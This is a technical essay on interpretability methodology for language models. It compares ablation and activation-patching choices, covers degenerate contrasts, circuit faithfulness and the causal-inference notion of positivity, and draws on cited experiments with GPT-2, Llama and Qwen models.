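In a made-up example, suppose a head outputs a single number, h, which is always close to 5. A later component copies the right name to the output, and h controls how strongly it does this. The logit difference is 0.7 × h.

| Prompt | Head's output | Normal logit difference | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.43 | 0 | 3.50 | 3.57 (from prompt 3) |
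| 2 | 5.0 | 3.50 | 0 | 3.50 | 3.43 (from prompt 1) |
| 3 | 5.1 | 3.57 | 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 (from prompt 2) |
| Average | 5.0 | 3.50 | 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Suppose a head outputs a value of about 5 on almost every prompt, and the model needs that value to produce the behaviour. Zero ablation removes the value and destroys the behaviour, so the head looks essential. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, which is also about 5, so the behaviour barely changes and the head looks unimportant. Both measurements are correct, because the model depends on the head's average output, but that output barely differs between prompts.

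The difference between the two results has a simple form. Let g be the amount by which the logit difference rises for each extra unit of h, which may vary from prompt to prompt. If the relationship is linear, then:

average cost of zero ablation = average of (g × h) = (average g × average h) + cov(g, h)

average cost of mean ablation = average of (g × (h − average h)) = cov(g, h)

The covariance cov(g, h) is positive if the head's output tends to be larger on prompts where the model uses it more. In the example, g is always 0.7, so the covariance is zero, and the drop in performance from zero ablation comes entirely from the head's average output (0.7 × 5 = 3.5).

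*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes a similar split for sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a second network identifies in a model's activations. Under zero ablation, the covariance term was the larger one in 52% of 46 estimates for GPT-2 but only 17% of 23 for Llama-3.1-8B. A feature's average level therefore often accounted for most of the apparent effect of zeroing it.

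A similar pattern appears with individual units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified the 1% of units in each of seven models that respond most to grammatical errors, then replaced their activations with zeros and, separately, with their means. In five of the models, the average activations were within about 0.0001 of zero, so the two replacements were nearly identical and the resulting drops in accuracy correlated at 0.988 or higher. GPT-2's averages are often far from zero, and its correlation was only 0.541. A researcher can easily check for this problem by looking at a component's mean activation before zeroing it.

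### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from a question about what ablation is for: what is the best performance the model could have achieved on a task without this component? Let D(a, m) measure how far the model's predictions on prompt a move from their usual values when the component is set to m. The optimal constant is

m* = the m that minimises the average of D(a, m) over the prompts in the task

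m* has no closed-form expression, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the do-operator to describe the same procedure as a search over interventions do(u = a), where u is the component's activation and a is the learned constant.

The case for the optimal constant depends on separating two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information the model was using, and spoofing is the harm from inserting information that is false or contradicts the rest of the model's activity. Li and Janson illustrate the distinction with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If that information is deleted, the best the model can do is give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher inserts the activation from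 the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of one and the loss is infinite. Resample ablation would therefore assign the component infinite importance, although the model used it for only one bit of information.

All total ablations delete the same information, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. The optimal constant never does more damage on average than any other total ablation. If a replacement is drawn at random, independently of the prompt, its expected damage is the average damage of the constants that could be drawn, and the best constant does no more damage than that average.

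Li and Janson compared the methods on the indirect-object task, using every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. They argue that spoofing therefore caused at least two thirds of the damage that the usual methods measured for a typical component.

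This makes optimal ablation a good answer to Li and Janson's question, but does not establish it as the true meaning of "removal". They acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition of a component's importance, and that every constant may convey some information. They also warn that optimised constants may bring out mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, although they think this unlikely for complex tasks. m* also depends on the set of prompts, so the same head has a different optimal constant on every task. If the rest of the model were linear and D were squared error, m* would be the mean.

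Developers could give a model a genuine null value by training it with dropout, so that later layers learn to treat zero as "no information". Li and Janson consider this but note that it would require retraining, which changes the model under study. Dropout would also tend to make the model spread each computation over many components, making it harder to interpret.

### How much the choice matters

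In 2023 Zhang and Nanda compared adding Gaussian noise with replacing key words, using the same prompts and models. In one test, they gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and replaced the landmark with another one. Earlier work with noise had found that factual recall depended on a group of MLPs in the early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda also found a peak in the MLPs' measured effect in these layers when they used noise, but the peak was two to five times lower when they replaced the landmark.

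Zhang and Nanda also investigated why the methods disagree, using the indirect-object task. Normally the Name Mover Heads give the right name an average attention of 0.58. After noise on the second "John", they divided their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' clean outputs fully recovered the behaviour after word replacement (a recovery score of 1.04) but recovered only about half of it after noise (0.49), so the noise had apparently done more than hide a name. Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement where possible, and in some arithmetic tasks it gave sharper peaks than noise, but they do not claim that the results from noise are illusory.

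The choice of words to corrupt also mattered. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the Name Movers, but when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost all of their techniques found all three.

Researchers test a circuit's faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and measuring how much of the original behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues had reported 87% for the indirect-object circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same circuit with variations of this method, such as using resample instead of mean ablation, or ablating connections between heads instead of whole heads. Some variations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. A negative score would mean that the circuit's output favours the wrong name. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had used the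 same method.

More recently, Oskin found that the choice can matter a lot in one test and hardly at all in another, even with the same components. Oskin identified the components behind individual predictions in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, then either removed them or removed everything else.

| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the identified components: prediction changes | 81% | 74% | 75% |
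| Keep only those components: prediction survives | 33% | 5% | 3% |

According to Oskin, the zero ablation figure in the second row is high because most of what the model writes at a position lowers the logit of the token it eventually predicts. Zeroing everything outside the circuit also removes these negative contributions, so the correct token's logit can end up higher than in the intact model. The 33% therefore partly reflects their removal.

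In other cases the choice makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads that Llama-3.1-8B uses for school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples of problems. *Beyond Importance* (2026), a study of factual recall in GPT-2 small, ranked the same component first under both methods and classified its two main groups of components the same way, though the effect sizes differed. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, a sensible precaution when researchers don't know in advance whether the choice matters.

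### Patches that could not be told apart

Even if different replacements give the same result, that result may have little to do with what the researcher inserted. Tai (2026), in *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches*, studied prompts that trick a model into giving the wrong answer to a mathematics problem, for example by showing it worked examples with wrong answers or by mixing in a misleading riddle. Tai let the model begin its response to the misleading prompt and, at the first generated token, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the state from a clean run on the same problem. If the model then gives the right answer, this may not mean that the patched state carried that answer or the reasoning that leads to it.

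Tai checked this by also inserting random numbers of a similar spread, zeros, and a clean state from a different layer. In one experiment on 22 problems with Qwen2.5-7B, the model never recovered the right answer without a patch. It recovered 10 times with the clean patch, 8 times with a random patch and 9 times with zeros. When Tai tried two more sets of random numbers, the random patch's score stayed between 8 and 11.

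As Tai says, this does not show that the patches are equivalent, because there were so few problems. The estimated advantage of clean over random patches was 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −18 to +27. Tai also ran three larger experiments with 100 problems each. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the model recovered the right answer.

| Model and type of trick | Problems | Clean | Random | Zero | Clean, from another layer |
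|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, worked examples | 22 | 45 | 36 | 41 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, riddle | 100 | 40 | 42 | 20 | 25 |
| Llama3-8B, riddle | 100 | 45 | 42 | 31 | 50 |
| Llama3-8B, worked examples | 100 | 70 | 52 | 52 | 12 |

In both riddle experiments, random numbers worked about as well as the clean state, and zeros worked less well. This suggests that the patch helped mostly by disrupting whatever was leading the model to the wrong answer, and that the size of the inserted vector mattered more than its content. The clean state had an 18-point advantage in the last experiment, but Tai tried only one set of random numbers there.

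Tai also proves that analyzing clean patches alone could not have revealed this. If a clean patch works 40% of the time, a random patch might also work 40% of the time or might never work, so the researcher has to run the random patch to find out.

In epidemiological terms, some versions of the treatment in the riddle experiments seem to be interchangeable. "Overwriting this layer with a vector of roughly normal size" may therefore have a fairly definite effect, even without further detail. The evidence supports this coarser description, but it doesn't justify saying that the patch restored the model's knowledge of the answer.

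### Definite but uninteresting questions

Pearl's defence of do(obesity = x) also applies to do(M = 0), because naming the replacement vector makes the question well defined. This is true of any vector, so a researcher could set head 9.9 to its output on the first line of *Hamlet* and measure the effect on the indirect-object task, but hardly anyone would want to know the answer. Whether a replacement is interesting depends on what the researcher hopes to learn. An engineer who plans to delete a head to make the model faster should use zero ablation, because the later layers will receive zeros from that head. A researcher who wants to know whether the head carries information about which name to output should use a replacement that differs only in the name. For the indirect-object circuit, Miller and colleagues similarly suggest using zero ablation to include the mechanism for outputting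 a name at all, and mean ablation to take that mechanism for granted.

Hernán and Robins's critics complained that specifying an intervention on obesity changes the question, and a similar complaint is reasonable here. "Zeroing head 9.9 lowers the logit difference by 2" is clear, but it is narrower than the claim about responsibility that made the experiment worth running. One way to keep the broader claim is to treat "remove" as Pearl treats a partly specified instruction, and report the range of results over all the replacements a reasonable person might use. For Oskin's first test that range is 74 to 81%, so it's fair to say removing the components usually changes the prediction. For the second it is 3 to 33%, which is too wide to summarise without naming the replacement.

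### Choosing the variables

An experimenter has to choose what to replace as well as what to replace it with. The do-operator does not determine whether to intervene on head 9.9, on one direction in its output or on all three Name Movers together. The experimenter has to decide this before any causal analysis can begin, and the decision limits what the analysis can find. For example, patching only whole heads cannot reveal that two halves of a head do different jobs.

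Some people argue that causal claims about networks rest on human judgement, however precise the patches are. The argument is strongest for claims such as "this head makes the model truthful". Somebody has to decide which answers count as truthful, and can check that decision only by reading examples and seeing whether the labels look right. Algorithms that discover their own variables also depend on human judgement, because a person chooses the data and the constraints and judges whether the results make sense.

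One could accept all this and still argue that it does little harm, because researchers can make their choices repeatable by publishing the definition of "truthful", the examples they labelled, the prompts and the replacement values. Anyone who disagrees can then change one of these and rerun the experiment.

Miller and colleagues resolved a disagreement about a circuit by stating which kind of ablation defined it. They studied a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program, so its workings were known. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection destroys this information, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation and not under resample ablation. An earlier study had run three circuit-finding algorithms based on resampling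 and scored them against the circuit for zero ablation, and all three fell short. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit for resample ablation, all three could recover it perfectly. The right choice of ablation here depends on whether keeping track of position counts as part of the task, which is a matter of judgement.

Explicit choices can still be bad. A study of total cholesterol, for example, could document every detail of its method and still give doctors a useless number. Researchers can partly test their choices by splitting a variable or changing the replacement and seeing whether the effect changes. Tai did something similar with the threshold for calling a clean patch's advantage large, setting it at 25 percentage points before running the comparisons and then reporting what other thresholds would have implied. For Llama3-8B and the riddle, the data ruled out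 an advantage of more than 12 points. Tai's conclusion that the clean state had no large advantage would therefore still hold with a threshold of 15 points, but with a threshold of 10 points the question would remain open.

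## Contrasts that cannot reveal a component's role

Specifying the replacement vector makes a patching question well defined, but some well-defined questions have the same answer whatever the component does. If a drug trial accidentally gives both groups the same pill, the groups will probably do equally well whether the pill helps or harms them. The same problem arises in patching with a degenerate contrast, which is a pair of prompts or activations whose comparison gives an uninformative result whatever role the component plays. Researchers can create one by accident in at least four ways.

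### When both prompts produce the same activation

If a component has the same activation on both prompts, so that M(a) = M(a′), then swapping one for the other changes nothing:

Y(a, M(a′)) = Y(a, M(a)) = Y(a)

Patching a component has no effect if its activation is the same in both runs, however the later layers use that activation. For example, the usual pair of indirect-object prompts differs only in the third name. Attention heads read only from their own position and earlier ones, so every activation before the third name is the same in both runs.

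The Name Mover Heads copy "Mary" from the position where it first appears, but a researcher who patches the whole residual stream there will find no effect at any layer. She might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that position. To learn anything about the position's role, she has to change a name in the first clause.

### When both prompts produce nearly the same output

Now suppose the corrupted prompt reverses the first two names: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is still "Mary", so the model might have a logit difference of 3.0 on the clean prompt and 2.9 on the corrupted one. A patch that raises the corrupted run's logit difference by 0.05 then scores

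(2.95 − 2.9) / (3.0 − 2.9) = 0.05 / 0.1 = 50%

If the two logit differences had been 3.5 and −3.5, the same shift would have scored 0.7%. The recovery formula divides the shift, and any error in it, by the gap between the two baselines, so with a gap of 0.1, an error of 0.05 changes the score by 50 percentage points. If the corrupted prompt had the higher logit difference, the score would also change sign.

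One pair with a very small gap between its clean and corrupted logit differences can distort the average recovery score. Suppose a patch shifts the logit difference by 0.05 on each of two pairs, whose gaps are 7 and 0.1. The recovery scores are 0.7% and 50%, so their average is about 25%. Dividing the total shift by the total gap gives 1.4%, which describes the patch's effect much better.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced some extreme scores to this problem. They studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs, found a separate circuit for each prompt, and measured each circuit's unfaithfulness, which is how far its score falls from the ideal value of 1. For one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 connections in the circuit but rose to around 80 as they added more. The worst scores usually came from prompts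 on which the full model's output hardly differed between the clean and corrupted versions. On those prompts, the raw gap between the circuit and the model tended to be smaller than usual. Wu and colleagues conclude that the huge scores are "merely a consequence of normalization".

Their analysis suggests that division does not fully explain the result. When the model's overall response is weak, its most important connections weaken more than the others, so connections outside the circuit account for a larger share of the remaining response. The circuit does explain a smaller fraction of the behaviour on these prompts, but the behaviour itself is very weak.

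### When the patch replaces everything the later layers read

Patching the whole residual stream between two layers necessarily reproduces the other run's output, and so do some much smaller patches. In the usual indirect-object pair, restoring the embedding of the third name turns the corrupted run into the clean run, so the recovery score is 1. Restoring the residual stream at the final position after the last layer also gives a score of 1, because the model computes its next-token logits from that position alone.

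Researchers often patch the residual stream at every layer and position and plot the scores as a map. If the two prompts differ in one word, the map for any transformer will show full recovery at the changed word before the first layer and at the final position after the last layer. The informative part of the map is the layers in between, where recovery moves from the changed word to the final position.

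Patching a single component can mislead in a similar but milder way. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the head and both words are still corrupted, because the neuron's restored value comes from a run in which everything before it was intact. This result is informative, since most neurons would fail this test, but it doesn't show that the neuron is the only part that matters. Noising would show that the head and both words matter too.

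### When the right answer stays the same

Instead of measuring logits, researchers sometimes count how often a patched model gives the answer their hypothesis predicts. If the model already gave that answer before patching, a patch that has no effect counts as a success.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of prompts, and the patch is predicted to leave the answer unchanged in 60 of them. A patch with no effect scores 60%. If a patch scores 70% and leaves those 60 answers unchanged, it produced the predicted change in only 10 of the other 40 pairs, or 25%.

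*MIB* supplies eight alternative versions of each indirect-object sentence, including one that reverses the first two names and keeps the answer. Whether this pair can reveal a head's role depends on the hypothesis. If the head carries the name "Mary", inserting its activation from the reversed sentence should leave the answer as "Mary", but so would a patch that had no effect. If the head instead carries the position of the name to copy, its activation from the reversed sentence, where Mary comes second, should change the answer in the original sentence to "John".

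### A first layer that recovers 99.5%

A result from a published experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model from Alibaba, looks like one of these failures. The clean prompt names four fruits and then lists three of them, the peach, the orange and the grape, so the next word should be "Mango". The corrupted prompt lists the mango instead of the orange, so the next word should be "Orange". The logit difference, "Mango" minus "Orange", was 9.35 on the clean prompt and −10.72 on the corrupted one, a gap of 20.07.

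Patching the output of the first MLP from the clean run into the corrupted run gave about 99.5% recovery. The first MLP seems far too early for the model to have computed which fruit is missing. The experimenter suggested that this MLP encodes basic facts about each word that are almost the same on both prompts, and that the score is spuriously high because the patch changes almost nothing.

A recovery score of 99.5% means that the patch raised the logit difference from −10.72 to about 9.25, almost the clean value. A patch that changed nothing would have left it at −10.72, for a recovery of 0%. The gap between the baselines is large, so dividing by a small number did not inflate the score. A patch with no effect would score close to 100% only if the code had mistakenly patched the clean run.

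A better explanation is that the patch replaced nearly everything the later layers use. The prompts differ in one word, and the first MLP's output at that word depends heavily on which word it is. If this output is much larger than the embedding it is added to in the residual stream, patching it gives the later layers something very close to the clean state. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 has a large influence on the output whatever the task, though Qwen may differ. This explanation also fits the experimenter's finding that restoring the whole stream at the final position recovered almost nothing before layer 12. The first MLP's effect must therefore come from an earlier position, most likely the changed fruit.

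The experimenter proposed checking the result by patching in the first MLP's output from an unrelated prompt, and expected a similarly high score. If the MLP's output were the same on every prompt, the score would be 0%. If the output encodes each word's identity, the patch should remove the information about the fruits and leave the model with no preference between them. The logit difference would then be zero, for a score of 10.72 / 20.07, or 53%. Both scores are far below 99.5%. A more decisive test would be to patch the first MLP's output at the changed fruit alone, which should give almost full recovery, and then at all the other positions, which should give almost none.

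### Contrasts that change several things at once

A contrast can avoid all these problems and still be hard to interpret, because its two prompts differ in several respects. Similarly, a trial of diet and exercise together can show that the combination works, but not which part is responsible. I'll call a contrast with several differences bundled. It isn't degenerate, because its result depends on what the component does.

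The indirect-object task allows several contrasts. The clean sentence contains the names Mary, John and John in that order, and the answer is "Mary".

| Names in the corrupted sentence | Answer | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, Mary | John | the answer and its position | the first clause |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | the answer | its position, and the fact that a name is repeated |
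| John, Mary, John | Mary | the answer's position | the answer |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | none | every name, and whether one is repeated | the grammar, and the need for a name |

Swapping Mary and John throughout, as in the second row, tests how the model represents the identity of the correct name. It can't reveal a component that only records that name's position, because the correct name comes first in both sentences. Substituting three new names tests more broadly which components take part in the task, including any that detect the repetition. But if a patch has an effect, the researcher can't tell whether the component tracks the names, their positions or the repetition.

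A damaged model also scores differently under the two contrasts. When the names are swapped, a denoising patch that only removes the model's preference can score 50%. With three new names, the corrupted logit difference should already be close to 0 because neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in the sentence, so the same patch scores about 0%. In noising, three new names are the riskier choice because the same damage looks like a complete loss of the behaviour rather than a 50% loss.

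Corrupting the prompt with three new names can also hide a component's role. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' clean output should steer the Name Movers away from the second name in the sentence, but that name is now "Bob", and there is no "Mary" to copy. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" may therefore hardly change, even though the S-Inhibition Heads are working as usual.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a finished hypothesis. This seems right, because a narrow contrast shows what each component tracks, while a wide one can reveal a variable missing from the proposed circuit.

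### How much the circuit depends on the prompts

Contrasts that test different things may also produce different circuits. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tested this on protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. The task was to recognise repeated stretches of a protein, and the paper compared several ways of corrupting the repeats. For inexact repeats, the smallest circuits came from substitutions based on BLOSUM, a standard table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. These circuits were largely contained in the circuits from other corruptions, and were about as faithful when tested with those corruptions. In this case, the choice of corruption mostly affected how many unnecessary components the circuit included.

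Changing the clean prompts as well can make a much bigger difference. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts in the verb task and found that they fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase any task in countless ways.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in the indirect-object task. Its method traces why each head attends where it does in a single run, without patching or a corrupted prompt, so a poor choice of corruption can't explain the results. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depended heavily on the order of the names. This complicates the contrasts in the table above, because reversing the first two names may change how the model finds the answer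 as well as the answer's position.

Two circuits can have different connections and do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but connections found only in one frequency's circuit also helped with words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with words of the same frequency found different circuits. The researchers' tests did detect a difference in small models trained to use two separate mechanisms.

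Low overlap between two circuits is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. A better test is whether a circuit found on one set of prompts still works on another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) applied this test to 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. One circuit in Qwen2.5-7B had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the prompt asked about the first object in a list, but only 0.27 when it asked about the eighth.

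These results are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Rai and colleagues included a task much like the copying task, and its circuits transferred in both directions in all nine pairs. The failures were on the indirect-object task, arithmetic, and questions about which object is in which box. Some tasks seem to have one mechanism that works for many prompts, while others have several.

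Mixing prompts from different tasks doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the circuits found on each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had apparently combined two mechanisms, which its high scores didn't reveal.

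### Checks to run before trusting a score

Researchers can detect most of these problems with a few cheap measurements.

**Donor distance** is the distance between the component's own activation and the one that replaces it. If it is zero, the patch can't reveal anything. If it is small compared with the usual distance between two unrelated prompts, a null result is weak evidence. A small distance does have the advantage of limiting how much the patch can interact with the rest of the model.

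Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, recommend recording the patched states as well as the outputs. This makes it possible to check whether new donor prompts provide new evidence. Kadu et al. repeated one analysis with some donor prompts held out as a test, but in 72 of 185 runs a held-out donor produced the same series of patched states as a donor they had already used, so the held-out prompts were partly repeats.

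Researchers should report the clean and corrupted logit differences next to every recovery score. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that marks a score as invalid when the gap between the two is close to zero or has the wrong sign. The library can also check whether a dataset has a usable logit difference before the circuit search begins, and it detects pairs in which the corruption leaves the answer unchanged.

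The corrupted prompt has to change the model's own answer as well as the correct one. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models close brackets in computer code, kept a corrupted prompt only if the model gave the new answer a higher logit than the old one.

A control patch that inserts a component's own activation shows how well a patch can score by doing nothing. This exposes tests whose expected answer is the same with or without the patch. A control patch that inserts an activation from an unrelated donor prompt shows how much of the effect depends on the donor prompt's content. If the patched model always reproduces the donor prompt's output, the patch is probably replacing everything that the later layers use.

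The fruit experiment shows how much a control can matter. Patching in the clean output of layer 12's attention heads recovered 79.9% of the gap. In a separate test, setting the same heads' output to zero in the corrupted run raised the logit difference from −10.72 to 0.08, a recovery of 54%, although zeros contain no information about fruit. If the two tests covered the same positions, only about 26 of the 79.9 percentage points depended on inserting the clean activation instead of zeros.

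A researcher who finds a head by swapping two names can also test it by reversing their order, introducing a third name and rephrasing the sentence. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a circuit on families of prompts that were not used to find it. If the head matters when the answer changes but not when only the answer's position changes, it probably carries the name. If it matters only when a repeated name disappears, it is more likely to detect repetition. The researcher should check the donor distance for each contrast before accepting either conclusion, because the head may seem not to matter only because its activation did not change.

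## Positivity: whether the patched state can occur

A patch can insert a precisely specified vector, avoid every degenerate contrast and still put the model into a state that no text would produce. Epidemiologists face a similar difficulty when they compare treatments that some people never receive. They rule it out by assuming positivity, which requires each treatment value to have some chance of occurring not just overall but in every kind of person studied. In symbols,

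Pr(X = x | L = l) > 0

for every treatment value x in the comparison and every l that occurs in the population. Here L stands for the characteristics that the researcher has to adjust for, such as age and general health. *Causal Inference* points out that other characteristics don't count. If eye colour has no bearing on the outcome, it doesn't matter whether anyone with blue eyes received the treatment.

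### Structural and chance violations

Positivity can fail by chance. *Causal Inference* analyses a study of 1,566 smokers to estimate how much weight people gain when they quit. The study includes four white women aged 66, none of whom quit, so it has no direct information about the effect of quitting on white women of that age. But women of 66 can quit smoking, and some women of 65 and 69 in the study did. A larger sample would probably include some women of 66 who quit. Without one, a statistical model can estimate the missing value from similar people.

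A structural violation would remain in a sample of any size. Suppose researchers want to know whether a workplace chemical shortens lives. People who are off work are more likely to be ill, so the researchers have to adjust for being off work. But nobody can be exposed while off work, so the probability of exposure in that group is exactly zero, and the researchers have to limit their conclusions to people who are at work.

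Researchers can check their data for violations of positivity, but a summary can hide them. Didelez gives an example in *Causal Reasoning and Inference in Epidemiology* in which breast cancer patients with no affected lymph nodes never received hormonal treatment. A histogram of lymph nodes made this obvious. But the treated and untreated groups seemed to overlap well when the analysis combined all the patients' characteristics into one estimated probability of treatment.

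### Why more covariates make it harder

Researchers usually adjust for as many characteristics, or covariates, as they can, because any they leave out might explain the result. But each extra covariate divides people into smaller groups. The smoking study adjusts for nine covariates in 1,566 people. Even if the researchers sorted every covariate except age into at most six categories, there would be over two million possible combinations.

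D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, show that the difficulty would remain even with unlimited data. The more a researcher knows about people, the better she can predict who gets the treatment, and positivity fails for anyone whose treatment she can predict with certainty. Many statistical methods need a stronger condition called strict overlap, which keeps the probability of treatment away from both extremes:

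η ≤ Pr(X = 1 | L) ≤ 1 − η

for some fixed η above zero. If η is 0.1, everyone has between a 10% and a 90% chance of treatment. It follows that no algorithm, however good, can guess from the covariates who received the treatment and be right more than 90% of the time.

Strict overlap also limits how much the treated and untreated groups can differ. Suppose η is 0.1, half the people receive the treatment, and there are p covariates, which are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. D'Amour and colleagues' bound then becomes

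average difference between the groups' means ≤ 8 / (3√p)

With 100 covariates, the two groups' means can differ by at most 0.27 standard deviations on average, and with 10,000 by at most 0.03. The groups must therefore be almost identical on most covariates, which is unlikely unless someone assigned the treatment at random. The bound is looser when the covariates are strongly correlated, because 100 versions of the same measurement contain little more information than one.

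### Changing the question to fit the data

When positivity fails, epidemiologists can ask about a less drastic intervention. In Didelez's example, no practical intervention fixes a child's sleep at a given number of hours, but parents could adopt a bedtime routine that increases it by 10%. This is called a modified treatment policy, an intervention in which the new treatment value depends on the value the person would otherwise have had.

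Suppose the children of a certain age in a dataset all sleep between 8 and 10 hours. The data can't show what would happen if they all slept 11 hours, because none of them do. Increasing everyone's sleep by 10% is easier to study, because a child who sleeps 8 hours would then sleep 8.8, as other children already do. A child who sleeps 9.5 hours would go up to 10.45, which is outside the range, so the researchers might apply the increase only to children who would stay within it.

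Another option is a stochastic intervention, which draws each person's treatment at random from a distribution the researcher chooses. For example, it might raise the proportion of children who sleep at least nine hours from 40% to 50%, but only in groups where some children already sleep that long. Positivity then has to hold only for values the distribution can produce. The disadvantage of both methods is that they estimate a different effect, so researchers can learn little about the effect of 11 hours of sleep from a study of 10% more sleep.

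### Why every informative patch violates positivity

A neural network gives positivity no chance at all. For a fixed prompt a, a component produces one activation, M(a), every time. So

Pr(M = m | prompt = a) = 1 if m = M(a), and 0 otherwise

Any patch that changes an activation therefore inserts a value that had zero probability on that prompt. The violation is structural, because no number of runs on that prompt would produce the value. This is the extreme case of the problem with covariates, since the prompt is a covariate that perfectly predicts the treatment. Similar cases are emerging in medicine. *A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation* (2018) lists clinical decision-support software and deterministic treatment rules among the reasons positivity may fail. If a hospital gives a drug to every patient above a certain blood pressure and to nobody below it,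 its records contain no untreated patients with high blood pressure.

When positivity fails, researchers with only observational data have no cases from which to estimate Y(a, m) directly, but someone patching a network can still compute it exactly. The failure affects what we can infer from the result about ordinary runs, because m never occurs on prompt a in those runs.

A less strict version of positivity is more useful. A researcher can condition on only the features of the context that affect how later layers use the activation, rather than on the exact prompt. Suppose a patch inserts an output of head 9.9 into a sentence about a store, and the head naturally produces that output in an otherwise similar sentence about a school. If the location doesn't affect how later layers use the output, the researcher can ignore it, like eye colour in the medical study, and treat the patched state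 as normal. But she has to judge which features matter, and she may be running the experiment to find that out.

### Does the value occur, and with what?

In a hypothetical model that reads computer code, component A outputs the number of brackets still open, and component B outputs 1 if any bracket is open and 0 otherwise. On ordinary code, the pair (A, B) can be (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1), and so on. A patch on this model can be unnatural in three ways.

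- **Marginal support** means that the component produces the inserted value on some ordinary prompt. B outputs both 0 and 1, but never 0.5, so replacing it with its average would fail this test.
- **Conditional support** means that the inserted value occurs together with the context that the patch leaves in place. If A is 2 and the researcher sets B to 0, the patch fails, although B is often 0 on other prompts.
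- **Joint support** applies when a patch changes several components, and means that their new values occur together. Taking A = 2 from one prompt and B = 0 from another would fail, even if the rest of the model were compatible with either.

The common kinds of patch differ in which of these they guarantee.

| Patch | Each value occurs | Occurs with the remaining context | New values occur together |
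|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros or averages | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| One component, from another prompt | yes | not guaranteed | only one value |
| Several components, from one other prompt | yes | not guaranteed | yes |
| Several components, each from a different prompt | yes | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| The whole residual stream between two layers, from one other prompt | yes | no context remains | yes |

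Only the patch in the last row is sure to give the later layers a natural state, but that patch can't locate anything. A smaller patch leaves more context for the new value to conflict with.

Positivity violations in networks can also be structural or due to chance. A dataset might contain no code with 40 open brackets, but someone could write some, so the absence of A = 40 is a chance violation that searching through more text would fix. No code could make an accurate A output 2 while an accurate B outputs 0, so the absence of that combination is a structural violation that would remain however much text we searched.

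Activations are long lists of numbers, and two prompts rarely produce exactly the same list. So a researcher has to check whether a similar activation occurs, and decide how similar it must be. For example, she can measure the distance to the nearest natural activation, or estimate how densely natural activations fill the region around the patched one. As with the breast cancer patients, an overall score can look normal while one important feature has a value that never occurs in that context.

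### Swapping coordinates between two points

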